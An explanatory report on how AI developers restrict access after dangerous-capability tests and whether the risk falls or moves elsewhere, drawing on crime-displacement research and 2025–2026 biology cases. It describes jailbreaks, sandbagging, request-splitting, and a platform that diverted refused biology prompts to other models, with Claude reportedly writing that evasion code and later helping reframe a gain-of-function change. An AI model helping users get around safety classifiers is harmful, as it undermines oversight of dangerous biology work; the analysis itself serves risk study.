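# What AI developers do after dangerous-capability tests: restricted access, and whether the risk falls or moves

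## What capability tests are for, and where a restricted risk can go

AI developers test whether their most capable models can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations, and developers usually run them before release. If a model has such an ability, or might have it, the developer may limit who can use the model or what they can use it for. Any such limit is an access restriction, whether it is a filter on certain questions or a decision not to release the model at all.

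METR, an organisation that also tests models itself, compared twelve AI developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that the most common concerns are that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, help someone carry out cyberattacks, or automate AI research at the level of a human expert.

### What the tests measure

In a simple cybersecurity test, the tester puts a program with a security flaw on an isolated computer, tells the model to break in, and checks whether it succeeds. Harder versions use flaws that nobody has reported yet, or a whole network instead of one program.

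Testers can't carry out a real biological attack, so they use simulations and other substitutes. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes one design in which novices work through a simulation of an attack's core steps, some with access to the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps.

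Trials with people are slow, so developers tend to start with quicker tests. They first compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that they already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, they test for a specific bottleneck, such as the laboratory skill that a novice lacks. In biology, the quick tests are now barely informative. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, wrote in February that its models now pass most of them, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, although the results don't prove that it is high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish.

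Capability tests differ from tests of how a model behaves by default. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separated what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, and called tests of the latter "alignment evaluations". A model that refuses every question about dangerous pathogens looks harmless in a test of default behaviour, but it may still have the knowledge and reveal it to anyone who gets past the refusal. A capability tester therefore has to work out whether a low score reflects ignorance, a refusal, or deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging").

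Most safeguards added after a test change what a model will do for a given person in a given setting. They leave the ability in place, so it remains available wherever those safeguards do not apply.

### From a threat to a release decision

The intended process has five steps: a threat model, a test, a threshold, a safeguard and a release decision. People inside the company make most of the choices.

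The threat model is a written account of how an AI model could contribute to severe harm. Developers usually write it with outside specialists. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves it. The threat model determines much of what gets tested, because a developer is unlikely to build a careful test for a threat it left out.

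The next step is testing. Shevlane and colleagues wanted outside researchers and auditors to take part, but thought nothing could replace the developer's own tests, since its staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it. At this stage, the developer mostly has discretion over how much effort to put into the tests. A team that gives the model poor tools or too few attempts will record a low score, and an outsider may be unable to tell that weak testing was the reason.

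The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of tested ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or limit access. The developer writes this threshold itself, and applying it can take judgment. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as METR quotes it, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat, and someone has to decide what counts as meaningful. Anthropic acknowledges that its own thresholds turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and says it applied the safeguards anyway when it could not tell whether a model had crossed one.

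OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns its Safety Advisory Group to recommend the level and type of safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision on development and deployment to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway. Outside reviewers, where Anthropic uses them, can publish criticism but cannot veto the decision.

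Competition also affects these judgements. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it has to make consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

### The safety frameworks in late 2026

Developers set out this chain in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. METR found that nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Those counts include an Anthropic policy that the company has since rewritten.

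OpenAI uses two capability levels. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. "Critical" is for capabilities that create an unprecedented kind of threat, and the promise then also covers development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that in cybersecurity, a Critical model with the right tools can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first placed a model at that level in September 2026.

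The framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that it would extend the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version among its posts from October 7 to November 9.

The other large developers' policies differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. In the texts that METR compared, Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Meta asks how far its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so an ability that attackers can already get elsewhere seems to count for less. xAI lists numerical thresholds that it "may utilize".

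Anthropic made the largest change. Its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. The earlier pledge to pause was not unconditional, though many people describe it that way. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was passing the same thresholds without equivalent ones. The 2023 original contained a narrower exception, for an "extreme emergency".

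Anthropic's main reason is a collective-action problem in which careful developers stop, careless ones continue, and the careless ones then set the pace of development. Anthropic adds that one company may be unable to achieve some of the stricter safeguards it had planned for later models. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, also relay a criticism of the old design. Crossing a threshold could trigger very costly measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. They worry that the change makes the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and that the reports Anthropic now promises instead rely largely on what the company says about itself. On balance, they still prefer an honest weaker policy to a strong one that the company would not follow.

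Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, has four thresholds: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For weapons, Anthropic commits to keep its existing protections or better ones, whatever competitors do. It commits to delay development and deployment only for models that cross the automated AI research threshold, and only if it has a clear lead over every rival or if all relevant rivals have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. An alarming biology result therefore commits Anthropic to filters and security but not to a delay.

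An alarming cybersecurity result does not trigger a specific safeguard under this policy, because none of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks. The old policy had no formal threshold for them either, though it listed cyber operations as a capability to assess. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now consider catastrophic harm from cyberattacks unlikely. The company can still pause or restrict whenever it chooses, and says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments do not cover. So when Anthropic restricts a model because of its hacking ability, it does so at its own discretion, and readers cannot check the decision against a rule written in advance.

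### Restrictions on users, on requests and on release

Under a restriction on users, the developer checks a person's identity or an organisation's purpose and gives those who pass vetted access to a less restricted model. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic named overall trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use as criteria for such partners. This kind of restriction depends on how reliable the check is, and it fails if someone else gains control of an approved account.

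A restriction on requests limits what people can ask a model to do, usually with a safeguard classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks those in a forbidden area. Anthropic's classifier scores the answer while the model is still writing it. Deciding what to block is hard because a defender and an attacker may send exactly the same request. For example, a security engineer who wants to fix a flaw and a criminal who wants to use it both ask the model to find it.

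A developer can restrict the release of a whole model by withholding it, postponing it, or starting with a small group and widening access as evidence of safety builds up. Shevlane and colleagues recommended this gradual approach, but also warned that even a scaled-back deployment of a sufficiently capable and poorly aligned model could pose extreme risk. Withholding a model from the public does not remove anyone else's access.

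In practice, developers combine these approaches. Anthropic's biology protections, for example, apply classifiers to all users but allow exemptions for trusted ones.

### Where a model can run, and who can watch

Each restriction covers some of the places where a model can run and leaves others alone.

| Where the model runs | Who uses it | Who can observe the use |
|---|---|---|
| Public product, such as a chat app | Anyone with an account | The developer; outsiders can also probe the product by using it |
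| Programming interface, through which other companies' software sends requests | Software firms and their customers | The developer sees the requests, but often not the person at the far end |
| Vetted access | Approved people and organisations | The developer and the approved organisation |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and automated agents | The developer, and any outsiders it lets in |
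| Test environment | Testers, and models in training | Whoever runs the test, if they monitor it |
| Open weights: files that anyone can download, change and run | Anyone with suitable hardware | Whoever controls the hardware; the developer cannot |
| Stolen or shared access | A thief, or someone on a borrowed account | With stolen files, only the thief; with a borrowed account, the developer sees requests under the wrong name |

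Outsiders can test a public product themselves, but they depend on the developer for information about internal use and test environments, and the developer's own monitoring may be incomplete. In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on the internal work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. It then widened the coverage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, now treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. Models in research run in sealed-off environments, internal deployment requires alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment adds protection against misuse at scale.

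Outsiders have begun to get some view of the hidden places. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will assess its models and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and must include an internal model if it poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models. Under that wording, Anthropic can leave out an internal model that is dangerous only because of its biology or hacking capabilities.

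### Two questions

The first question about each case is whether a worrying test result led to a restriction. Dates and documents can often answer this, but not always, because a developer can restrict a model that hasn't crossed any threshold, and may have cost or secrecy in mind as well as safety.

It is a separate matter whether the restriction lowered total risk, meaning the risk across every row of the table and across other developers' models as well. A filter may work perfectly on a public product while the harm it was meant to prevent happens somewhere else. When a restriction moves harm or risk in this way instead of removing it, the result is displacement. How to measure it is a problem of its own, and it need not happen at all: a person who meets a refusal may simply give up. The possible routes are these:

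- **To another model:** a blocked user switches to a competitor's model or to an open-weight one.
- **To another user:** someone with vetted access shares it, sells it or loses control of it, or a thief takes the model's files.
- **To another place:** the developer withholds the model from the public but keeps running it internally, or a test environment fails to contain it.
- **To another method:** a user disguises a forbidden request, or splits it into parts that each look harmless.
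- **To another time:** the same ability becomes freely available later, and the restriction has bought only a delay.

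## How to tell a reduction in risk from a displacement

Criminologists have dealt with a version of this problem for decades, because critics often object that local crime-prevention measures, such as better locks or extra patrols, only move crime elsewhere. Researchers have developed ways to measure this displacement and found that it is usually limited. Their methods suit AI quite well, but it is less safe to assume that their finding applies to AI.

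### How often crime moves

An offender who meets an obstacle can change place, time, target, method or type of offence. A different offender can also take over the opportunity. The opposite of displacement is a diffusion of benefit, in which crime also falls where the measure doesn't apply.

In 2009 the criminologists Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder or less rewarding. They counted each time an evaluator had looked for displacement or diffusion. The table gives their results, as reported in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, next to possible counterparts in AI.

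| What changes | Example from crime | Possible AI counterpart | Times examined | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Burglars move to the next neighbourhood | A blocked user downloads an open-weight model | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | Burglars turn to robbery | A user who can't get malware asks for scam messages | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | Burglars break into shops instead of homes | An attacker with a weaker model picks a less protected victim | 80 | 33% | 24% |
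| Method | Burglars use the front door once gates close off the back alley | A user splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | Offenders wait until a patrol ends | A user waits for an unrestricted model of the same ability | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| Offender | A new drug dealer replaces one in prison | Another group opens an account after the developer bans the first | not counted | – | – |

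Across all the examinations, displacement appeared in 26% and diffusion in 27%. The usual summary is that displacement is the exception and diffusion is just as likely.

Nearly half of the examinations in that summary concerned place, the only category in which diffusion was more common than displacement. In the other 300, displacement appeared in 84 (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). These less reassuring figures may be the better guide here, because switching to another AI model resembles a change of place but involves no travel.

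All of these percentages are rough. The reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" an effect. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, Guerette's guide for the US Justice Department's COPS Office, warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident answer. This is partly because evaluators usually design a study to detect the main effect of a measure. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement* (Weisburd and Green, 1995) argues that such a design is poorly suited to detecting displacement. Only 13 of the 102 evaluations had the data to compare displacement with the original gain. In those, the crime that moved to another place was usually less than the crime prevented.

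Later reviews of policing concentrated on small areas reached similar conclusions. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, found diffusion of benefits at least as likely as displacement, though the research funder 3ie, which catalogues such reviews, rates confidence in this one as low. Braga and colleagues (2012) found a small but statistically significant diffusion of benefits across 13 studies.

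According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whether crime moves depends on how motivated the offender is, how familiar the alternatives are, and whether good opportunities lie nearby. A casual shoplifter won't cross the city to steal just because the local supermarket has improved its security. When police closed streets and increased patrols around a prostitution market in London, many of the women gave up prostitution, and researchers learned that they had been doing it mainly because it was an easy way to make money.

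Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, attributed diffusion to two mistakes that offenders make: they are unsure how far the added risk extends, and they come to believe that a crime is no longer worth the effort. Similarly, a would-be attacker who hears that one AI company reports users to the police may assume that all AI companies do.

But two of the three factors look worse for AI. Someone blocked from one chatbot may be able to open another in a new browser tab, and it works in much the same way. The third factor is motivation. A curious person who meets a refusal may well give up, but a committed criminal has a strong reason to try another model, and dangerous-capability tests are mostly about committed criminals.

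### Closed markets and seized websites

Online crime offers a closer parallel, because customers there can also switch with a few clicks. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) followed Bitcoin payments on 31 large illegal markets. Between 2013 and 2019, 24 of them closed abruptly, some because of police raids and others because of scams. Total trade fell only temporarily after these closures, since users quickly moved to markets that were still open. The study pooled the raids with the scams, so it can't show whether raids discourage people more than scams do.

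Forum posts also suggest that users moved to other markets after AlphaBay and Hansa closed in 2017. *Characterizing Activity on the Deep and Dark Web* (2019) found that posting about a rival, Dream Market, in three forums peaked a week after Hansa closed. This is weaker evidence than the Bitcoin payments, because people can post about a market without buying or selling there. Displacement had also helped the police earlier, when AlphaBay closed and many of its users moved to Hansa without knowing that Dutch police were monitoring its server.

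The most detailed evidence concerns "booters", websites that sell attacks which knock a victim offline by flooding it with traffic. They cost a few dollars a month and take almost no skill to use. In December 2018 an international police operation seized 15 booter domains. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) identified a new address for one of the seized sites. Within three days of the seizure, the new address was among the million most visited websites. Someone had registered it six months earlier and left it unused until the takedown.

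Police tried again on a larger scale four years later. In December 2022 they seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those in operation, and in May 2023 they seized 13 more. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*, using an unusual amount of data. Some of them had helped police prepare the operation, and the researchers hosted the page that visitors to the seized sites saw. They combined records of those visits with estimates of web traffic to other booters, about 47 million attack records from three monitoring sources, the booters' own statistics, and chats among users.

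Over half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, after a median of one day. All of those seized in the second wave came back, after a median of two days. The new addresses attracted 80–90% less traffic than the old ones. Worldwide attack volume fell by 20–40% after the first wave and hardly at all after the second. The effect lasted about six weeks at most.

Most visitors to the seized sites and their replacements never returned, which suggests a lasting success, but the attack records show a much less favourable result. Those records cover attacks from any source, so they are a better measure of harm but a less precise measure of what booters did. Chats among users suggest that the repeated operations also made the business feel less safe and that some operators left it, an effect that attack counts can miss.

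Earlier measures against booters moved the trade to other payment methods and meeting places. When PayPal closed booters' accounts in 2017, their revenue dropped and they switched to cryptocurrency. When the largest hacking forum of the time banned booter advertisements, the trade scattered across separate Discord and Telegram channels, where outsiders have more trouble following it.

A much cheaper measure had a longer effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, and the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements did. The other countries serve as a comparison group, which the seizures lacked because they affected every country.

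### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, combined the three things an evaluator needs (the restricted place, the likely destination and a comparison) in one number, the weighted displacement quotient:

(B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

A is the number of incidents in the restricted channel, B the number in the likely destination, and C the number in a control, a comparable channel that the restriction should not affect. The 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after the restriction. Dividing by C removes the general trend, so the top of the fraction is the change in the destination and the bottom is the change in the restricted channel.

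If A has fallen relative to C, the bottom is negative, and the result reads as follows:

- **Above 0:** incidents in B fell as well, which suggests a diffusion of benefit. Above 1, B improved more than A did.
- **Between 0 and −1:** incidents moved to B, but fewer than the restriction prevented in A.
- **Below −1:** the increase in B outweighs the gain in A.

At exactly −1, the two changes cancel out. These readings apply only if A has fallen. If incidents rise by 20 in both A and B while C stays level, for example, the quotient is +1, which looks like a complete diffusion of benefit even though both areas have got worse. Bowers and Johnson therefore hold that an evaluator can attribute displacement to a measure only if the measure reduced crime in its target area.

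In an invented example, a developer restricts a model, and incidents involving it fall from 100 to 40. Incidents involving an open-weight model rise from 50 to 70. The control stays at 1,000.

(70/1,000 − 50/1,000) / (40/1,000 − 100/1,000) = 0.02 / −0.06 = −0.33

Incidents fell by 60 in one place and rose by 20 in the other, so a third of the reduction was displaced and the total fell by 40.

Now suppose that AI misuse was growing everywhere and the control rose to 1,250.

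(70/1,250 − 50/1,000) / (40/1,250 − 100/1,000) = 0.006 / −0.068 = −0.09

If the control grew by a quarter, most of the estimated displacement disappears, even though the figures for A and B are unchanged. B would have reached 62.5 incidents without any restriction, so only 7.5 of its 20 extra incidents could be attributed to displacement. A would have reached 125, so the estimated number of incidents prevented there rises from 60 to 85. A developer could therefore make its restriction look much more effective by choosing a fast-growing control.

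Undercounting can distort the quotient more than a bad control can. Suppose the control is again 1,000, and observers saw every incident in B before the restriction but only half of them afterwards. If the true number afterwards is 70, they record 35. The quotient becomes −0.015 / −0.06 = +0.25, so a real displacement looks like a diffusion of benefit. If 70 is instead the number they recorded, the true number is 140 and the quotient is 0.09 / −0.06 = −1.5. In that case the restriction has made things worse, with 60 fewer incidents in A but 90 more in B.

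An evaluator who doesn't know the detection rate can still calculate how low it would have to be to cancel the gain. In this example, incidents in B would have to reach 110 to offset the 60 prevented in A. If observers recorded 70, there is no net reduction once they detect less than about 64% of the incidents in B. Evaluators can also underestimate displacement when the detection rate stays the same. If observers miss half of the incidents in B in both periods, the true rise is from 100 to 140, and the quotient is −0.67 instead of −0.33.

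The COPS Office guide includes a real case from a run-down neighbourhood in Lancashire, England, where police combined enforcement with better lighting, fencing and youth programmes. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The guide prints a quotient of 0.411, but its counts give 0.26. Either figure means that the surrounding area also benefited, but less than the target area. The guide estimates that the project prevented about 131 crimes across the two areas.

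The destination also has to be a sensible choice. If it's much larger than the restricted area, ordinary variation will hide any crime that moved there. The guide suggests trying several destinations of different sizes. In *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, Cahill (2011) did this for housing projects under reconstruction in two American cities, using rings that reached 1,000 and 2,000 feet from each site. In Washington, nearly every version of the calculation pointed to diffusion. In Milwaukee, the results were mixed, and some quotients indicated displacement.

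Cahill stresses that the quotient is only descriptive. It has no margin of error, and it becomes erratic when its denominator is close to zero. A related test, the weighted displacement difference, subtracts the changes instead of dividing them, so researchers can estimate how large a change chance alone would produce. With about five incidents per period in each of four areas (the target, the destination and a control for each), the net fall would have to exceed 12 to be statistically significant. When incidents are rare, even a successful restriction may therefore produce no detectable fall in the counts.

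### Applying this to AI

For common kinds of misuse, such as help with scams or ordinary hacking, an evaluator could in principle estimate every term of the quotient. The main risk of error is in A. A developer that installs a filter can count the requests it blocks, and the number of forbidden answers falls almost automatically, but the developer seldom knows how many people went on to cause harm, which is what matters. A control for comparison is also hard to find, because new models come out every few weeks and change every channel at once. Misuse that the restriction doesn't cover might serve as one, provided that blocked users don't turn to it.

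Incidents also differ in severity. If burglars turn to petty theft, the COPS Office guide calls the displacement benign because total harm still falls. *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights* (Wheeler, 2020) adapts the weighted displacement difference so that each type of crime can count according to the harm it does. Weights can reverse a conclusion. In the invented example, the quotient of −0.33 would become −1.67 if an incident with the open-weight model did five times as much harm as one with the restricted model. The weights are a judgement, so an evaluator should publish the unweighted counts too.

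The quotient can't be calculated for the worst harms because there are no incidents to count. If no AI-assisted biological attacks occur before or after a restriction, for example, the quotient is zero divided by zero. Evaluators instead have to test what people could do under different conditions of access.

One such comparison is between the same model with and without its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that either result alone can mislead. A test without safeguards estimates what someone could get from stolen model files or after defeating the filters. A test with them estimates only the minimum someone can get from the public product, because people keep finding new ways around refusals.

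Whether a developer can safely release a model depends on whether it has a dangerous ability and how reliably it refuses harmful requests. A model that lacks the ability and refuses reliably is probably safe to release in any form. If it refuses unreliably, it may be safe for now, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model. A model that has the ability and refuses reliably may be suitable for a product the developer controls, but not for open release, and the developer must protect the model's files from theft. If it refuses unreliably, the developer should not release it until the safeguards improve.

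The same researchers tried this on four models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used innocuous-looking chemistry questions as a substitute. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The models are obsolete and the researchers call their pass marks arbitrary, but the example still shows that a knowledge test alone would have put the two models in the same class.

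Neither test covers what a blocked user can get elsewhere. An evaluator needs to estimate the marginal risk to account for that, meaning the extra risk that a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and other models. OpenAI and Meta both tried to put this idea into a threshold, OpenAI with the phrase "counterfactual assistance" and Meta with "uniquely enable".

Suppose, in another invented example, that 10 out of 100 novices complete a dangerous task with a search engine alone, and 30 with the best open-weight model. With the new model, 12 succeed if it has safeguards and 40 if it doesn't. If novices give up after a refusal, the safeguards prevent 28 successes, the difference between the new model's two results. If they all switch to the open-weight model instead, the safeguards prevent only 10, and if half switch, 19. The benefit therefore depends on how many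 people switch, which no test of the restricted model can measure. It also changes with every new open-weight release, although even a temporary lead over open-weight models can give defenders useful time.

If developers base release decisions on marginal risk, each comparing its model with its rivals' latest ones, every new model may appear to add little risk while the total keeps growing. An evaluator should therefore report the absolute result as well as the marginal one.

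### Misuse that the provider can't see

The undercounting in the worked example is normal in AI. When a user stops sending forbidden requests, the provider's records look the same whether that person gave up or moved to a model on a private computer. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that once a developer has released a model's files, it can't monitor how people use them, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. They acknowledge this even though Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, releases open-weight models itself.

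They also note that this kind of displacement is limited, because running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. They therefore expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. This makes amateurs somewhat less of a concern, but it also means that the users most able to switch to these models are the ones a developer should worry about most.

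Other people may see part of what the provider misses. Police and security companies investigate attacks, victims report them, and criminals discuss their tools in forums, as the booter customers did. But an investigator who finds malware often can't tell which model helped to write it, or whether any did.

A developer's ability to detect misuse can also change when it restricts access, because developers often add monitoring at the same time. If the developer then detects a larger share of the misuse on its own product, recorded incidents may rise while actual incidents fall.

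Few AI cases will have all the evidence a criminologist would want. Without data on where misuse would likely move, a fall in misuse through the restricted channel can establish neither that total risk fell nor that it was displaced.

### A checklist for the cases

- Did the developer publish the test result and the terms of the restriction, and does it give the result as its reason?
- Did anyone test the same model both with and without its safeguards?
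- How much more can it do than the best alternative that blocked users could already get?
- Has anyone counted actual harm before and after, and not only refusals or closed accounts?
- Where would blocked users most likely go, and does anyone have figures from there?
- What share of the incidents there could an observer see, and how low would it have to be to cancel the gain?
- Is there a fair comparison that the restriction did not affect?
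- Did the remaining or relocated incidents become more or less severe?
- Did anyone keep watching long enough to see users adapt?

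## Biology safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new protections against biological misuse. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, with similar protections. Both companies could no longer rule out through testing that their products were dangerous, though neither had shown that they were.

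### Why the two companies acted

In one of Anthropic's tests, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored an average of 25%, while those who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%. Those who had Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released on the same day as Opus 4, averaged 42%.

Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections unless a model was clearly below a capability threshold. Anthropic said it didn't yet know whether Opus 4 needed these protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, and Sonnet 4 did too. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing the new protections before it had a model that required them.

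OpenAI's decision is harder to trace to a test result. In June 2025 it still rated o3, one of its most advanced reasoning models, below its "High" threshold for biology, BGR reported. ChatGPT agent then performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. The biology tests were largely written questions about planning and laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High anyway, making it the company's first product in that class, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI called this a precaution and acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold.

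The product may explain part of the change. ChatGPT agent could operate websites, run code in a terminal and connect to a user's files, and OpenAI mentioned terminal access and a broader group of users as new risks. OpenAI soon treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High too.

*Risky Business*, a paper from the nuclear and biological security nonprofit NTI, praised OpenAI for acting before it had firm evidence. The precaution also required a fairly small sacrifice, because both products still went on sale and the new filters affected only a small part of what people used them for. Withholding either product on equally uncertain evidence would have required a far larger sacrifice from its developer.

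### Filters on requests, with exemptions for some researchers

Classifiers monitored conversations with Opus 4 in real time and blocked a narrow band of weapons-related biology, so most Claude users would have noticed little. More powerful classifiers searched afterwards for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which extract detailed answers to most questions in a forbidden field. Its bounty programme had found one by launch, according to *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company fixed the weakness and paid the finder $25,000.

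ASL-3 also required protection against theft of the model's files. Anthropic designed the new security to withstand sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, but did not claim it would stop a determined government.

OpenAI likewise screened the agent's biology conversations automatically and could suspend accounts. Both companies exempted some trusted users. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program offered vetted institutions a less restricted model for work such as biodefence.

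Everyone else could use the products without proving their identity, because the filters screened requests, not users. This protects privacy and spares millions of harmless users an identity check, but it also means that refused users can usually reword their requests and try again. When Opus 4 came out, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company removes users who persistently try to jailbreak Claude. A removed user can still open another account or switch to another company's model.

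### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on how much help the filters could have prevented comes from an experiment that same summer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a physical laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. The participants attempted tasks that together represented the core steps of a virology procedure. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

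In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the whole sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The main result is imprecise because so few participants succeeded. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 in favour of the AI group. A large difference in percentage points is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the completion rate.

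In Anthropic's planning exercise, Opus 4 greatly improved the plans people wrote, but models of the same period made no detectable difference to how many people could finish the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks do not capture hands-on skill. Novices may also fail to get expert answers out of a model, or to apply them over a long series of steps.

Both companies were therefore probably guarding against a smaller risk from novices with 2025 models than the written tests suggested. The filters may still have been justified. Opus 4 went on sale before the trial began, so Anthropic could not have known the result, and even a small improvement could matter if enough people tried. The trial provides little evidence about later models and none about trained scientists, who already have the laboratory skills that the novices lacked.

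### What Anthropic found in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on September 10, 2026, describes five biology cases involving trained scientists, whose research could lead to medicines or vaccines but could also support biological weapons. The scientists had evaded Anthropic's ban on access from certain countries, and several had links to state institutions or state-funded programmes. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld the names of the countries and laboratories. It banned the accounts it found and used the cases to improve its safeguards.

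| Research | What the biology classifier did | What the users are known to have done next |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for altering the chikungunya virus | Blocked the requests | The operator of their platform returned within days and diverted refused prompts to other models |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | Worked with weaker Claude models until the ban; nothing reported afterwards |
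| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | Allowed it | Nothing reported |
| Computer design of molecules based on venoms | Mostly allowed it | Nothing reported |
| Computer redesign of toxins | Mostly allowed it | Nothing reported |

The chikungunya case is the most detailed account of what happens after a refusal. Anthropic's classifier blocked the application in May 2026. The company investigated because the research was planned for a military institute, and found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists. The platform routed its traffic through the United States to hide its origin. It also used a "zero data retention" service, under which the provider does not keep the content of conversations.

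The platform's developers knew that the classifier annoyed their customers, so they built a fallback that passed refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, and its partners took down the networks that had carried the traffic. The operator returned within days and was soon developing the platform from consumer subscriptions under new identities. The operator then changed the service to send biology prompts directly to more permissive models. Before each new version was released, an automatic test checked that forbidden prompts did not reach Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator had presented it as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

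This case involved three of the routes described earlier: new accounts, other models and disguised requests. The filter worked as Anthropic had designed it to, but the research continued with help from elsewhere. Claude later helped edit documents that presented the results and described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain.

The bird-flu researcher also switched models, but with a better outcome. According to Anthropic, the classifiers on its stronger models left this person with Sonnet 4 and, after its retirement, Haiku 4.5. Over several weeks and thousands of messages, the researcher used the two models for help with study design, data analysis and writing. Anthropic judged most of this help clerical, and substantially less useful than a stronger model's would have been. If the company's own estimate is right, the switch was benign. Sonnet 4 was also an Anthropic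 product, released alongside Opus 4 in 2025 without the ASL-3 protections.

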